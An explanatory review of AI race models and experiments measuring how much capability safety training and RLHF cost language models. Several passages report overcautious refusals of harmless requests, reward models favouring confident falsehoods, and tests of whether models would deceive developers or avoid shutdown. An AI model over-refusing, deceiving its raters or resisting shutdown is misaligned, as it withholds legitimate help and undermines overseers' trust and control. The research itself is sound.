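If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are a 33% and a 78% risk of a setback. Above 78%, the risk is high enough to keep teams working safely without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, the teams would all be better off working safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway. Below 33%, unsafe work spreads and also leaves the teams better off than safe work would.

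These formulas are discouraging for anyone who hopes the race will end if safety barely slows teams down. If unsafe teams are only 1.1 times as fast, safe conduct still requires a setback risk of about 70%. As the speed advantage shrinks towards zero, that threshold falls only to 67%, because the teams are otherwise equal and even a tiny advantage wins the whole prize. The same problem arises in the earlier game when two rivals of equal capability are visible to each other.

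Copying an opponent doesn't help in a short race either, although it often sustains cooperation in other repeated games. By the time a team has seen its rival cut corners and responded, the rival has a winning lead. More competitors make safety harder to sustain, because a single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones. With five teams and v = 1.5, the risk needed to keep them acting safely rises from 78% to 94%.

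Safe conduct does much better in a long race, where teams get most of their income from the individual rounds. The condition for teams that copy their opponents then no longer depends on the speed advantage, and the cost of safe work becomes important. With a market worth 4 per round and a safety cost of 1, the values Han and colleagues used, these teams can compete with unsafe ones once the setback risk exceeds 25%. Reducing the cost to 0.1 would lower that threshold to 2.5%. Detection also lowers the threshold. At the original cost, it falls to about 17% if customers or regulators expose unsafe work in half the rounds and the work earns nothing in those rounds.

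The type of tax therefore matters as much as its size. A company that makes money by selling one model after another can afford safety that costs a little money. But if it expects that whichever team first reaches some decisive level of AI will take everything, even a short delay may be unacceptable.

Han and colleagues also concluded that regulation can do harm where the risk is low, by slowing innovation that would benefit all the teams in the race. They considered setbacks that also hurt rival teams, but their measure of welfare leaves out harm to the public, so it can't justify leaving a dangerous technology unregulated.

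Teams might also police each other. In the model in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe teams could slow down an unsafe rival by giving up some of their own speed. Punishment strong enough to stop both teams made safe conduct prevail wherever it would benefit the teams collectively. Where the risk was low, punishment could hold back useful work, but rewards for safe teams did not.

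How often teams act unsafely also depends on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed the teams in networks where a few had many rivals and most had only a few. Unsafe conduct was much less common than when every team competed with every other. Arranging the teams in a regular grid made almost no difference, so the improvement came from some teams having more rivals than others. Regulating a few well-connected companies may therefore influence a whole industry.

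### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game online. They analyzed the choices of 338 participants, who competed in pairs for a prize of 100 points. Unsafe work was 1.5 times as fast and also earned more in every round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. A winner who had always chosen unsafe work had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group.

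Participants often chose unsafe work, even in the 90% group. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and they found no significant difference. In the 2019 model, players should switch from unsafe to safe work at 78%, between those two levels. The experiment matches the model only approximately, because its prize was less dominant and losers faced no setback. Still, people clearly responded to risk less sharply than the formula predicts.

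Participants responded more to each other. In the fullest analysis, when the race was level and a participant had just played safe, the odds that they would play unsafe next were almost twice as high if their opponent had just played unsafe. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though this result was weaker. Both findings come from exploratory analysis, and the design doesn't establish that the opponent's move caused the response. The findings are consistent with the fear that one company's shortcuts will encourage others to take them.

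The experiment provides no evidence about whether safety slows AI companies down, because its rules made unsafe work faster. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same game with the same speeds. They warn that the idealized game does not fully represent a real AI company.

### A cost that nobody measured

All these models assume how much safety slows a team down. Armstrong and colleagues subtracted s from a team's score, and Han and colleagues chose a value for v. The models can show what would happen if safety slowed teams a lot or a little, but not how much it actually does. If precautions didn't slow a team, or made it faster, every team in the 2013 game would choose complete safety, because none would gain by cutting precautions.

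Modelers still tend to assume a positive safety tax. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a possible international ban on superintelligence, treats safety as "a tax on capability" because tests and gradual release take time. Exceptions include *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), whose model also covers cases in which the tax is small or nonexistent.

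μ would be hard to measure for a real race. In the 2013 game, s is the probability that the winning AI doesn't cause a disaster. To find the tax, a researcher would need to know how much capability or time a company gives up for each increase in s, and how this compares with the differences between companies. Neither can be calculated from a three-point drop on a reading test after RLHF. RLHF that makes a model more polite and useful without making disaster less likely raises the team's capability but not its safety.

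The 2013 game also simplifies by assuming that each additional bit of safety slows a team by the same amount. Some real precautions cause almost no delay, while others may cause a great deal. Companies have no competitive reason to skip the ones that cause no delay. In a race, they could therefore keep ordinary safeguards and still drop the time-consuming protections that matter most in a catastrophe.

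In the models, the teams also know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real developers might cut corners because they underestimate the danger, even without competition, or become much more careful if a test frightens them. The models leave out risk compensation, in which people use a system more dangerously because it has become safer.

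## Experiments on what RLHF did to capability, 2021 to 2023

From late 2021, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI tested language models before and after alignment training. These were the first measurements of a cost that the race models had only assumed. Large models lost little on standard tests and became much more useful. However, the people who rated the models' answers mostly rewarded helpfulness, so the results are weak evidence about the cost of preventing deception or catastrophe.

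### A test with only a prompt

The earliest of these experiments used a prompt instead of RLHF. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each request. In these conversations, an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given, so the prompt made a model act like that assistant without further training.

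The team tried this on models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training). On two tests of writing short Python programs, the prompt made the smaller models clearly worse, apparently because it confused them, but it improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of all sizes scored slightly lower with the prompt, though changing the format of the questions affected scores far more.

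The prompt also made the models' writing less toxic, and larger models improved more when the text to be continued was toxic. But a prompt is a very light form of alignment, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger methods might still reduce capability.

### How RLHF works

RLHF is a stronger method because it changes the model's parameters. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors.

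Contractors first wrote good answers for some of roughly 13,000 prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers or from the contractors themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.

Next came comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the model. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons. The team used them to train a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. The gap between two scores is a prediction of which answer a person will prefer:

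P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. If A scores two points more than B, it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the answer that the contractor preferred and y_l is the other one. If the preferred answer scores two points more, the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points less, the loss is 2.13, so training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. The target is noisy because the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

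In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answers about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Contractors don't rate anything at this stage, so the model can train on far more answers than people could read.

This step can go wrong because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments. A language model trained against it for long enough can find answers that score well but that people don't like any better. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found signs of this at Anthropic. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a language model against only one of them. Scores from both reward models rose together until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the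 other.

Ouyang and colleagues limited the problem by subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the model that had learned from the demonstrations:

reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3β. The model can therefore change its behavior only where the gain in score is worth it. Bai and colleagues used a similar penalty, but made it so weak that they suspected it was unnecessary.

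### InstructGPT's gains and losses

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

To test this result, the team checked whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of its own raters. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred it at about the same rate as those raters did. The team also checked whether the test prompts favored InstructGPT, because customers had written them for a model that follows instructions. Prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results.

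The small model's advantage over GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size, came from following instructions rather than from greater knowledge. GPT-3 often continued the text in some other direction instead of doing what the user had asked. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Leike thought most customers would probably prefer InstructGPT even if the base model could use much more computation for each answer, and OpenAI later sold ChatGPT, which had the same kind of training.

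But RLHF also made the models worse at some standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and a test of translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and worried that it would encourage people to use unaligned models.

Their remedy was to keep reminding the model of its original training. While reinforcement learning improved its answers, they also trained it to predict ordinary text from the collection used for GPT-3. The full quantity to maximize was

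average of {r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]} + γ × average of log π(text)

where the second average is over the ordinary text and γ sets how much it counts. This reduced the losses on all the tests, and InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It remained behind on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Contractors liked the answers about as much as before, so the remedy cost little in usefulness. Making the drift penalty stronger worked less well, since it greatly reduced the reward without fully restoring the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

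It is hard to say how much the remaining losses would have mattered to customers. Classification and question answering, which standard tests often cover, made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57%. Contractors preferred InstructGPT almost four times out of five to versions of GPT-3 trained on two large collections of standard language tasks. But a customer who needed translation could still have had good reason to choose the base model.

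### What it cost in computation, money and time

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that performs a thousand trillion operations per second. Training the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning run took 60, together less than 2% of the computation for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model.

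Leike put the development tax at 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost, and computation was only part of that. His figure leaves out general research that might produce a method that works however capable AI becomes, which is the work that people worried about loss of control would most want to count. Leike thought this research might be a one-time cost of building AGI, but said it shouldn't count toward the cost of aligning current models because they could be made more aligned without it.

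The delay was larger in relative terms. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike estimates nine months for GPT-3 and gives a later figure of three months. These would be half and a sixth of the length of an 18-month project. Yudkowsky had predicted a delay of half for a far more demanding kind of safety. Both of Leike's figures are one insider's estimates for a single company.

### Larger models lose less

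Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison across seven model sizes, this time with RLHF. Their raters held conversations with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. Some asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest answer. Others tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful answer, so that the team could train models to avoid such answers.

Bai and colleagues then compared the trained models with their base models on seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and language. The small models scored much worse than their base models. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored better than their base models, except on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. When the prompt contained examples, they scored about the same. The dividing line was at roughly 10 billion parameters, so a researcher who had tested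 only small models would have found strong support for the old assumption. The team warned against drawing conclusions about alignment from small models alone.

Anthropic's researchers thought large models lost less capability from RLHF because they learn new skills from fewer examples and forget less of what they already know. Another possible reason is that almost all the feedback was about answers from models with 52 billion parameters, so it may have suited small models badly. Size probably doesn't explain everything, since OpenAI had needed to mix ordinary text into training to limit the losses in a family of models that included one with 175 billion parameters. The two companies also used different training methods and mostly different tests.

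Bai and colleagues also applied RLHF to models that already had extra training in Python. Although the feedback contained hardly any code, the largest model became modestly better at programming. Giving the original coding model a good prompt worked slightly better, so RLHF may have made an existing ability easier to use without adding much to it. RLHF gave no advantage when the prompt contained faulty code, even though a helpful assistant should try to write correct code anyway.

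"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022) gave an "almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training damages the abilities of large models. This was a reasonable summary of its tests, but they compared the trained models only with base models.

### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) repeated the before-and-after test on a much stronger model. The company gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to the GPT-4 base model and to the version trained with RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

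The results for individual exams varied widely:

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| AMC 12, a mathematics contest | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| Advanced Sommelier, theory | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| Average of all 28 exams | | 73.7% | 74.0% |

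After RLHF, scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. Many of the large changes are probably chance, because the exams were short. The 13-point drop in microeconomics, for instance, amounts to only four questions. The fall on the medical test is harder to attribute to chance because, though small in percentage terms, it amounts to about 35 of 1,080 questions. It barely affects the average, which gives the 25-question mathematics contest the same weight as the medical test. The average is good evidence against a large general loss, but a customer in one field could still have ended up with a worse model.

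OpenAI didn't make the same comparison for written answers because the base model follows instructions poorly, which would have put it at a disadvantage. Much of what RLHF does is correct that weakness. Multiple-choice exams mostly measure what a model knows, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 had acquired its ability on them mainly before RLHF.

Additional training clearly made GPT-4 less well calibrated. When the base model gave an answer an 80% probability, the answer was right about 80% of the time. After the additional training, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely. This matters for safety because people and software can use a model's confidence to decide when to check its work. But the same training greatly improved GPT-4's performance on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods.

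### The price of harmlessness

Bai and colleagues came closest to comparing a safe assistant with the helpful one that a competitor that neglected safety might sell. They trained some models only to be helpful and others to be both helpful and harmless. The helpful-only models were much easier to provoke into harmful behavior, but raters judging helpfulness alone preferred them. The safer model was therefore at a disadvantage against such a competitor's product, even though it easily beat its own base model.

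Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted strongly in the training data. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Larger reward models were better at learning both. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times its usual weight, the smallest reward model became 7.4% less accurate at judging helpfulness, while the largest became only 1.5% less accurate. This suggests that the alignment tax might shrink as models improve, though they still expected caution to reduce performance somewhat.

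Some of the alignment tax came from how Anthropic had collected its data. Earlier versions of the assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A model can easily score high on harmlessness by refusing or deflecting, and raters had always chosen the more harmful answer, which showed the model what to avoid but not how to respond well. Training on a larger share of requests for help partly solved the problem. Anthropic's later paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) again treated helpfulness and harmlessness separately, starting with a purely helpful assistant and then training it to be harmless.

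OpenAI had the same difficulty with GPT-4. An early version refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, although buying them is legal. The company responded by having GPT-4 grade answers against written rules during training, and it rewarded the model both for refusing dangerous requests and for answering harmless ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Determined users could still get around the safeguards, so the exam scores don't measure how much capability would have been lost by making them reliable. Ordinary exam questions also wouldn't detect over-refusal on sensitive subjects.

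InstructGPT provides even less evidence about how much protection against harmful requests reduces capability. The instructions for collecting its training data put helpfulness first when a user asked for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, but the model usually followed harmful instructions, so its better obedience also made it more useful to people with bad intentions. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

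The competitive disadvantage of preventing deception is even harder to estimate, because RLHF can penalize only what raters notice. Anthropic's raters often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work, even though their instructions said that lying isn't helpful and they could have checked a link in seconds. In another test, researchers wrote two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work, one admitting ignorance and the other giving a confident explanation with several wrong numbers. The reward model scored the wrong explanation much higher. Training against such a model would reward convincing falsehoods, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument about undetected wrong goals.

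Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied average rather than worst-case behavior, and they worried that their models might be aligned only "on the surface". Ouyang and colleagues likewise said that their approach didn't directly address the problems of aligning superhuman systems. Measuring how much capability a model loses when deception is prevented would require a way to tell an honest model from one that had merely learned to satisfy its raters, and neither team had one. For catastrophic misuse, researchers would need to set a level of protection against determined attackers and then measure how much capability a model loses in reaching it. Later experiments on newer models came closer to doing that.

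## Experiments on what safety training costs newer models

Most of the early RLHF experiments trained models to be helpful and harmless at once, so they couldn't isolate how harmlessness training affected capability. In 2025, researchers began to separate the two by taking a model that was already useful and training it to refuse harmful requests. They measured the tax as the drop in its score on general tests after that training.

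### A thousand refusals

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Their main model, s1.1-32B, started as an ordinary chat model with 32 billion parameters. Extra training on worked solutions made it much better at mathematics and science, but also much more willing to answer harmful questions.

Huang and colleagues then trained it for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. They tried two sets of replies. In one, each reply was a short stock thought followed immediately by a refusal. In the other, taken from a dataset called SafeChain, each reply contained long reasoning before the answer.

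| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% | |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% | |
| After SafeChain training | 56.3% | 30.8% | 7.1 points |
| After direct-refusal training | 32.5% | 0.8% | 30.9 points |

The safest version reasoned worse than the original chat model did before its reasoning training. The direct-refusal training took only ten minutes on eight processors, so the drawback was almost entirely lost performance. A company could hardly sell a reasoning model that had lost half its reasoning ability, so on this result alone, the assumption that safety brings a steep competitive disadvantage looks right.

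However, the loss in reasoning ability varied a lot between models. After SafeChain training, a DeepSeek model of the same size lost only one point, or two questions out of 198, on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points on the same test and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before. Neither result fits a fixed rate of trade-off between safety and reasoning.

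Huang and colleagues suspected that the source of the training text mattered. A DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain replies, so the DeepSeek model in the test was trained on text much like its own output.

### Training on someone else's words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that suspicion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, using a smaller, 7-billion-parameter relative of s1.1-32B. Before safety training, they had the model rewrite each example in its own words, but kept the original wherever the rewrite rambled or commented on the task.

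Ordinary training on direct refusals cut the model's average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten refusals cut it only to 48.7%. The model then handled 96.3% of harmful requests safely, slightly below the 99.5% after ordinary training. With two other datasets, training on rewritten text still lowered the reasoning score by about 14 and 16 points.

Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively, while adding more of the original examples damaged its reasoning further. The model could apparently already recognize harmful requests and needed only a little training to refuse them.

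Even text in a model's own words is a fixed script, and the model may not have answered that way if left alone. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, therefore dropped the script. They made two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student answers a request as it normally would. The teacher never changes, but it sees an extra instruction to refuse harmful requests or to help with harmless ones. At each token (a word or part of a word) in the student's answer, training compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token, and moves the student's towards the teacher's. The measure of their disagreement is

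D = Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

where the sum covers all possible next tokens. Suppose the only choices for the first word are "Sure" and "Sorry". If the student gives "Sure" a 90% chance and the teacher gives it 10%, D is 1.76. If they agree, D is zero and that token has almost no effect on training.

For harmful requests, the disagreement was greatest in the first ten tokens and had faded after about thirty, because the early tokens of a reply usually determine whether the model complies. Ordinary training weights every token in a reply equally, so much of it changes text that has little to do with compliance.

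Fu and colleagues tested their method on five models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. On average, it lowered scores in mathematics, science and programming by 0.4 points. Training on fixed replies that the models wrote themselves lowered scores by 3.5 points, and training on another model's replies lowered them by 4.5.

### Safety training as forgetting

Two other teams changed how training updates a model's parameters. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* treats much of the loss in capability as forgetting. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in a direction called the gradient, and a direction that makes the model safer may also undo something it learned earlier.

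The remedy is to find out which directions matter for general ability and keep the safety steps away from them. Every few steps, the method calculates gradients on a small sample of ordinary tasks, with 100 to 200 examples of each kind. It turns these into a set of perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, and then removes from the safety gradient g whatever lies along them:

new g = g − Σ (g · u_j) u_j

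With only two parameters, a safety gradient might be (3, 4) and the protected direction (1, 0). Removing the part of the gradient along that direction leaves (0, 4), so training changes only the second parameter.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use a more permissive rule. They train a model on safety and reasoning together, and remove the overlap only when the two gradients conflict. If r is the reasoning gradient, the rule is

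new g = g − [min(0, g · r) / |r|²] r

If r is (1, 0), the safety gradient (3, 4) also helps reasoning, so it stays unchanged. If r is (−1, 0), the two conflict, so the new gradient is again (0, 4).

In both methods, the mathematics guarantees only that a very small step won't harm the abilities in the sample. Real steps are larger, and a sample of mathematics problems doesn't protect translation. Some loss can therefore remain:

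| Experiment | Models | Tax with ordinary safety training | Tax with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, direct refusals | One, 7 billion parameters | 39.3 | 9.1 |
| Fu and colleagues | Five, 0.6 to 8 billion | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, two rounds of safety training | Llama, 8 billion | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| The same | Qwen, 7 billion | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Sun and colleagues | Three, 1.5 to 14 billion | 2.1 | −0.4 |

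The figures are average points lost on each team's own general tests, so the rows aren't comparable. Sun and colleagues also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest model in these experiments. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

Losses on some individual tests were larger than the averages suggest. All five of Fu and colleagues' models scored lower on both mathematics tests, by between 0.4 and 11.6 points, and two models' averages rose only because their programming scores did. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model lost only 0.7 points on average but six on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

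Some of the reduction in the performance tax also came from accepting less safety or training for longer. In the Llama experiment, gradient projection lowered scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests, from 99.9% to 94.5% on one and from 59.4% to 45.8% on the other. In a comparison of training requirements, it lengthened a run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so part of the performance tax moved into the development tax.

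### Costs that reasoning tests miss

A mathematics test contains nothing that a cautious model would refuse, so a model can keep its score while becoming much less willing to help. Before safety training, the DeepSeek model that Sun and colleagues tested for refusals turned down 4.7% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. Their method raised that rate to 47.7%. Adding training on harmless requests of this kind lowered it to 22.3%, still almost five times the original rate.

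Refusals can also hide knowledge a model has. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models questions from opinion surveys in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries. Models with full instruction training refused 23.9% of questions on sensitive subjects, such as domestic violence and religious tolerance, and 12.4% of benign ones.

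The researchers then looked at the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers when it refused. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the survey, these hidden answers scored 0.718, while the answers that models gave to sensitive questions scored 0.690. The slightly higher score suggests that the models still had the knowledge after training taught them to refuse. In one model with 32 billion parameters, successive stages of training raised refusals of sensitive questions from 9% to 19% and then 36%, but the answers it did give became no less accurate.

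Among 17 models of known size, size did not correlate significantly with how often they refused (Spearman correlation 0.169, p = 0.517), though 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. GPT-5, whose size OpenAI hasn't disclosed, had almost no gap in refusals between sensitive and benign questions and gave the most accurate answers on sensitive ones, so a capable model doesn't have to refuse sensitive questions much more often. Zahraei and colleagues call this gap a safety tax, but they measured it by comparing two kinds of question, not by testing models before and after safety training. They also used only 29 sensitive questions.

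A model may also answer a request but give less information. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four large open models with versions modified to remove their tendency to refuse. Another AI judged which version gave the more helpful answer to harmless but suspicious-looking requests in six languages. On two of the three sets of requests, refusals explained little of the difference in helpfulness. When both versions answered, the judge's preference depended mostly on how practical and complete the answers were.

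People writing in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean or Thai usually lost more helpfulness than people writing in English, and many also got less protection from harmful answers. The exception was Qwen3, where speakers of some other languages seemed to lose less helpfulness, but only because its safeguards often failed to respond to them.

### Compared with what?

Few of these experiments compared the safe model with what a careless rival would sell, which is the fair baseline for measuring competitive disadvantage.

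Huang and colleagues added safety training at the very end, with no other material mixed in. A competent developer wouldn't train a model this way, so their 31-point loss probably overstates what such a developer would see. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* may understate the loss, because it started with chat models whose makers had already given them some safety training and measured only the effect of adding more.

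Sun and colleagues trained their models on mathematics and programming as well as safety, then compared them with the originals. The negative tax they found therefore doesn't show that safety training improved the models. A rival that trained only on mathematics and programming might end up further ahead.

Another approach is to remove a finished model's refusals and see whether it improves. Halloran (2026) tested six open models this way in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, and their general scores fell by about 2% on average even with the gentler of two removal methods. This is some evidence that the refusals weren't holding back general ability, but removing them wouldn't restore any ability that safety training had erased.

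The best comparison is between two models that differ only in their safety data. Yoon and colleagues trained such a pair on a small scale from a base model with 8 billion parameters. Both versions received the same 60,000 ordinary examples. One then got 20,000 more of the same kind, and the other got 20,000 safety examples in English. The judge preferred the version without safety data 57.9% of the time for requests in English, but only 41.6% of the time on average in four other languages. Safety training therefore hurt answers in English the most, the opposite of the pattern in most of the released models, so which language is hurt most depends on the training recipe.

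*Alignment Pretraining* made a similar comparison from the beginning of training. It trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, and for some of them, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which AIs behave well in dangerous situations. Each model then answered questions about what an AI would do if, for example, it could deceive its developers or avoid being shut down. On the main set of questions, the ordinary base model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time.

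After all the models had received the same further training, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven capability tests. The model with the added documents scored 45%, or 47% if the documents came only near the end. Each model took about 20,000 processor-hours, so the researchers could do only one run of each and couldn't tell how much of the difference was chance.

This is the only experiment here aimed mainly at loss of control, and it found only a small loss in performance. But choosing the right answer from two options is far easier than behaving well when a real opportunity to misbehave comes up. The models were also too weak to carry out complicated deception.

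Model size limits the other results too. Most of these models are much smaller than the ones companies sell, and earlier RLHF experiments found that small models lost more performance. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the smallest model lost the most and the largest Qwen model gained. That is a reason to expect smaller losses in the leading commercial models, but outsiders can't check because they have neither those models' parameters nor the details of their safety training.

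### Measuring the safety that the tax pays for

Comparing taxes also requires a sound measure of safety, which many popular tests don't provide. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined chat models' results on a dozen capability tests into a single score, then checked whether the highest-scoring models also did best on safety tests.

More capable models also tended to score higher on two common tests of alignment. The correlation with capability was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which an AI grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the answer they prefer. Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so the alignment tests were about as closely tied to capability as another capability test would be. A company could raise its "alignment" score by training a larger model, then claim to have improved safety without making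 the model less capable. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

Tests of harmful behavior seem less prone to the problem. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The correlation it found between capability and misalignment weakened from −0.45 among 21 models to −0.16 among 40, although the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out the first. A weak correlation means that developers can't rely on greater capability to make a model safe, but it doesn't show whether making the model safe would reduce its capability.

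*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) studied 56 tests and found that tests with the same safety label often ranked models differently, while capability tests with a shared label mostly ranked them similarly. Two teams that both report a tax "at 95% safety" may therefore be measuring quite different things.

Capability tests can miss some losses in ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used tests, 29 of which could no longer separate the best models well. One of Fu and colleagues' models scored 97% on a mathematics test. A model with a score that high could lose some of its ability to solve harder problems without the test showing it.

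### Inherent cost or poor method?

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says in its definition of the safety tax that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". The later experiments don't support so strong a claim. Xie and colleagues removed three-quarters of a large loss by rewording the training examples, a change unrelated to how cautious the model should be. Most of the damage to reasoning seems to come from flaws in the training method, which developers have a strong commercial reason to fix.

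The usefulness a model loses by refusing requests is harder to recover. Better judgment can stop a model from rejecting a request just because it contains an alarming word. But a toxicologist and a poisoner may send the same question, and a model given only the question has to help both or neither. Some loss of usefulness is unavoidable in such cases unless the developer can find out who is asking.

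The small losses in capability also came with limited protection. After Fu and colleagues' training, Qwen3-8B resisted human-written attempts to get around its safeguards 99.3% of the time. But at least one attempt succeeded for 61.6% of the 159 harmful tasks in the test, and an attacker needs only one. None of these experiments measured how much capability a model would lose if it were trained until no attempt succeeded.

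## Market evidence that better-behaved models sell, and how strategists read it

Researchers can measure how many benchmark points a model loses to safety training, but only sales show whether customers mind the loss. Sales are strong evidence that customers want models that follow instructions and behave decently, but much weaker evidence that they will pay for protection against catastrophe.

### From base models to ChatGPT

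OpenAI's customers were the first to switch to a better-behaved model. Most of them preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, and in January 2022 the company made it the default in its service for software developers. At the end of November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot with the same kind of training. The bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023, far more than had used any base model.

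People dispute how much of this growth came from RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and gave it most of the credit. Christiano (2023) defended his early RLHF work at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and offered other explanations in the comments. He said that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with the public, that anyone could easily try it, and that most people hadn't noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, was also significantly more capable than GPT-3. Christiano thought that training it only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

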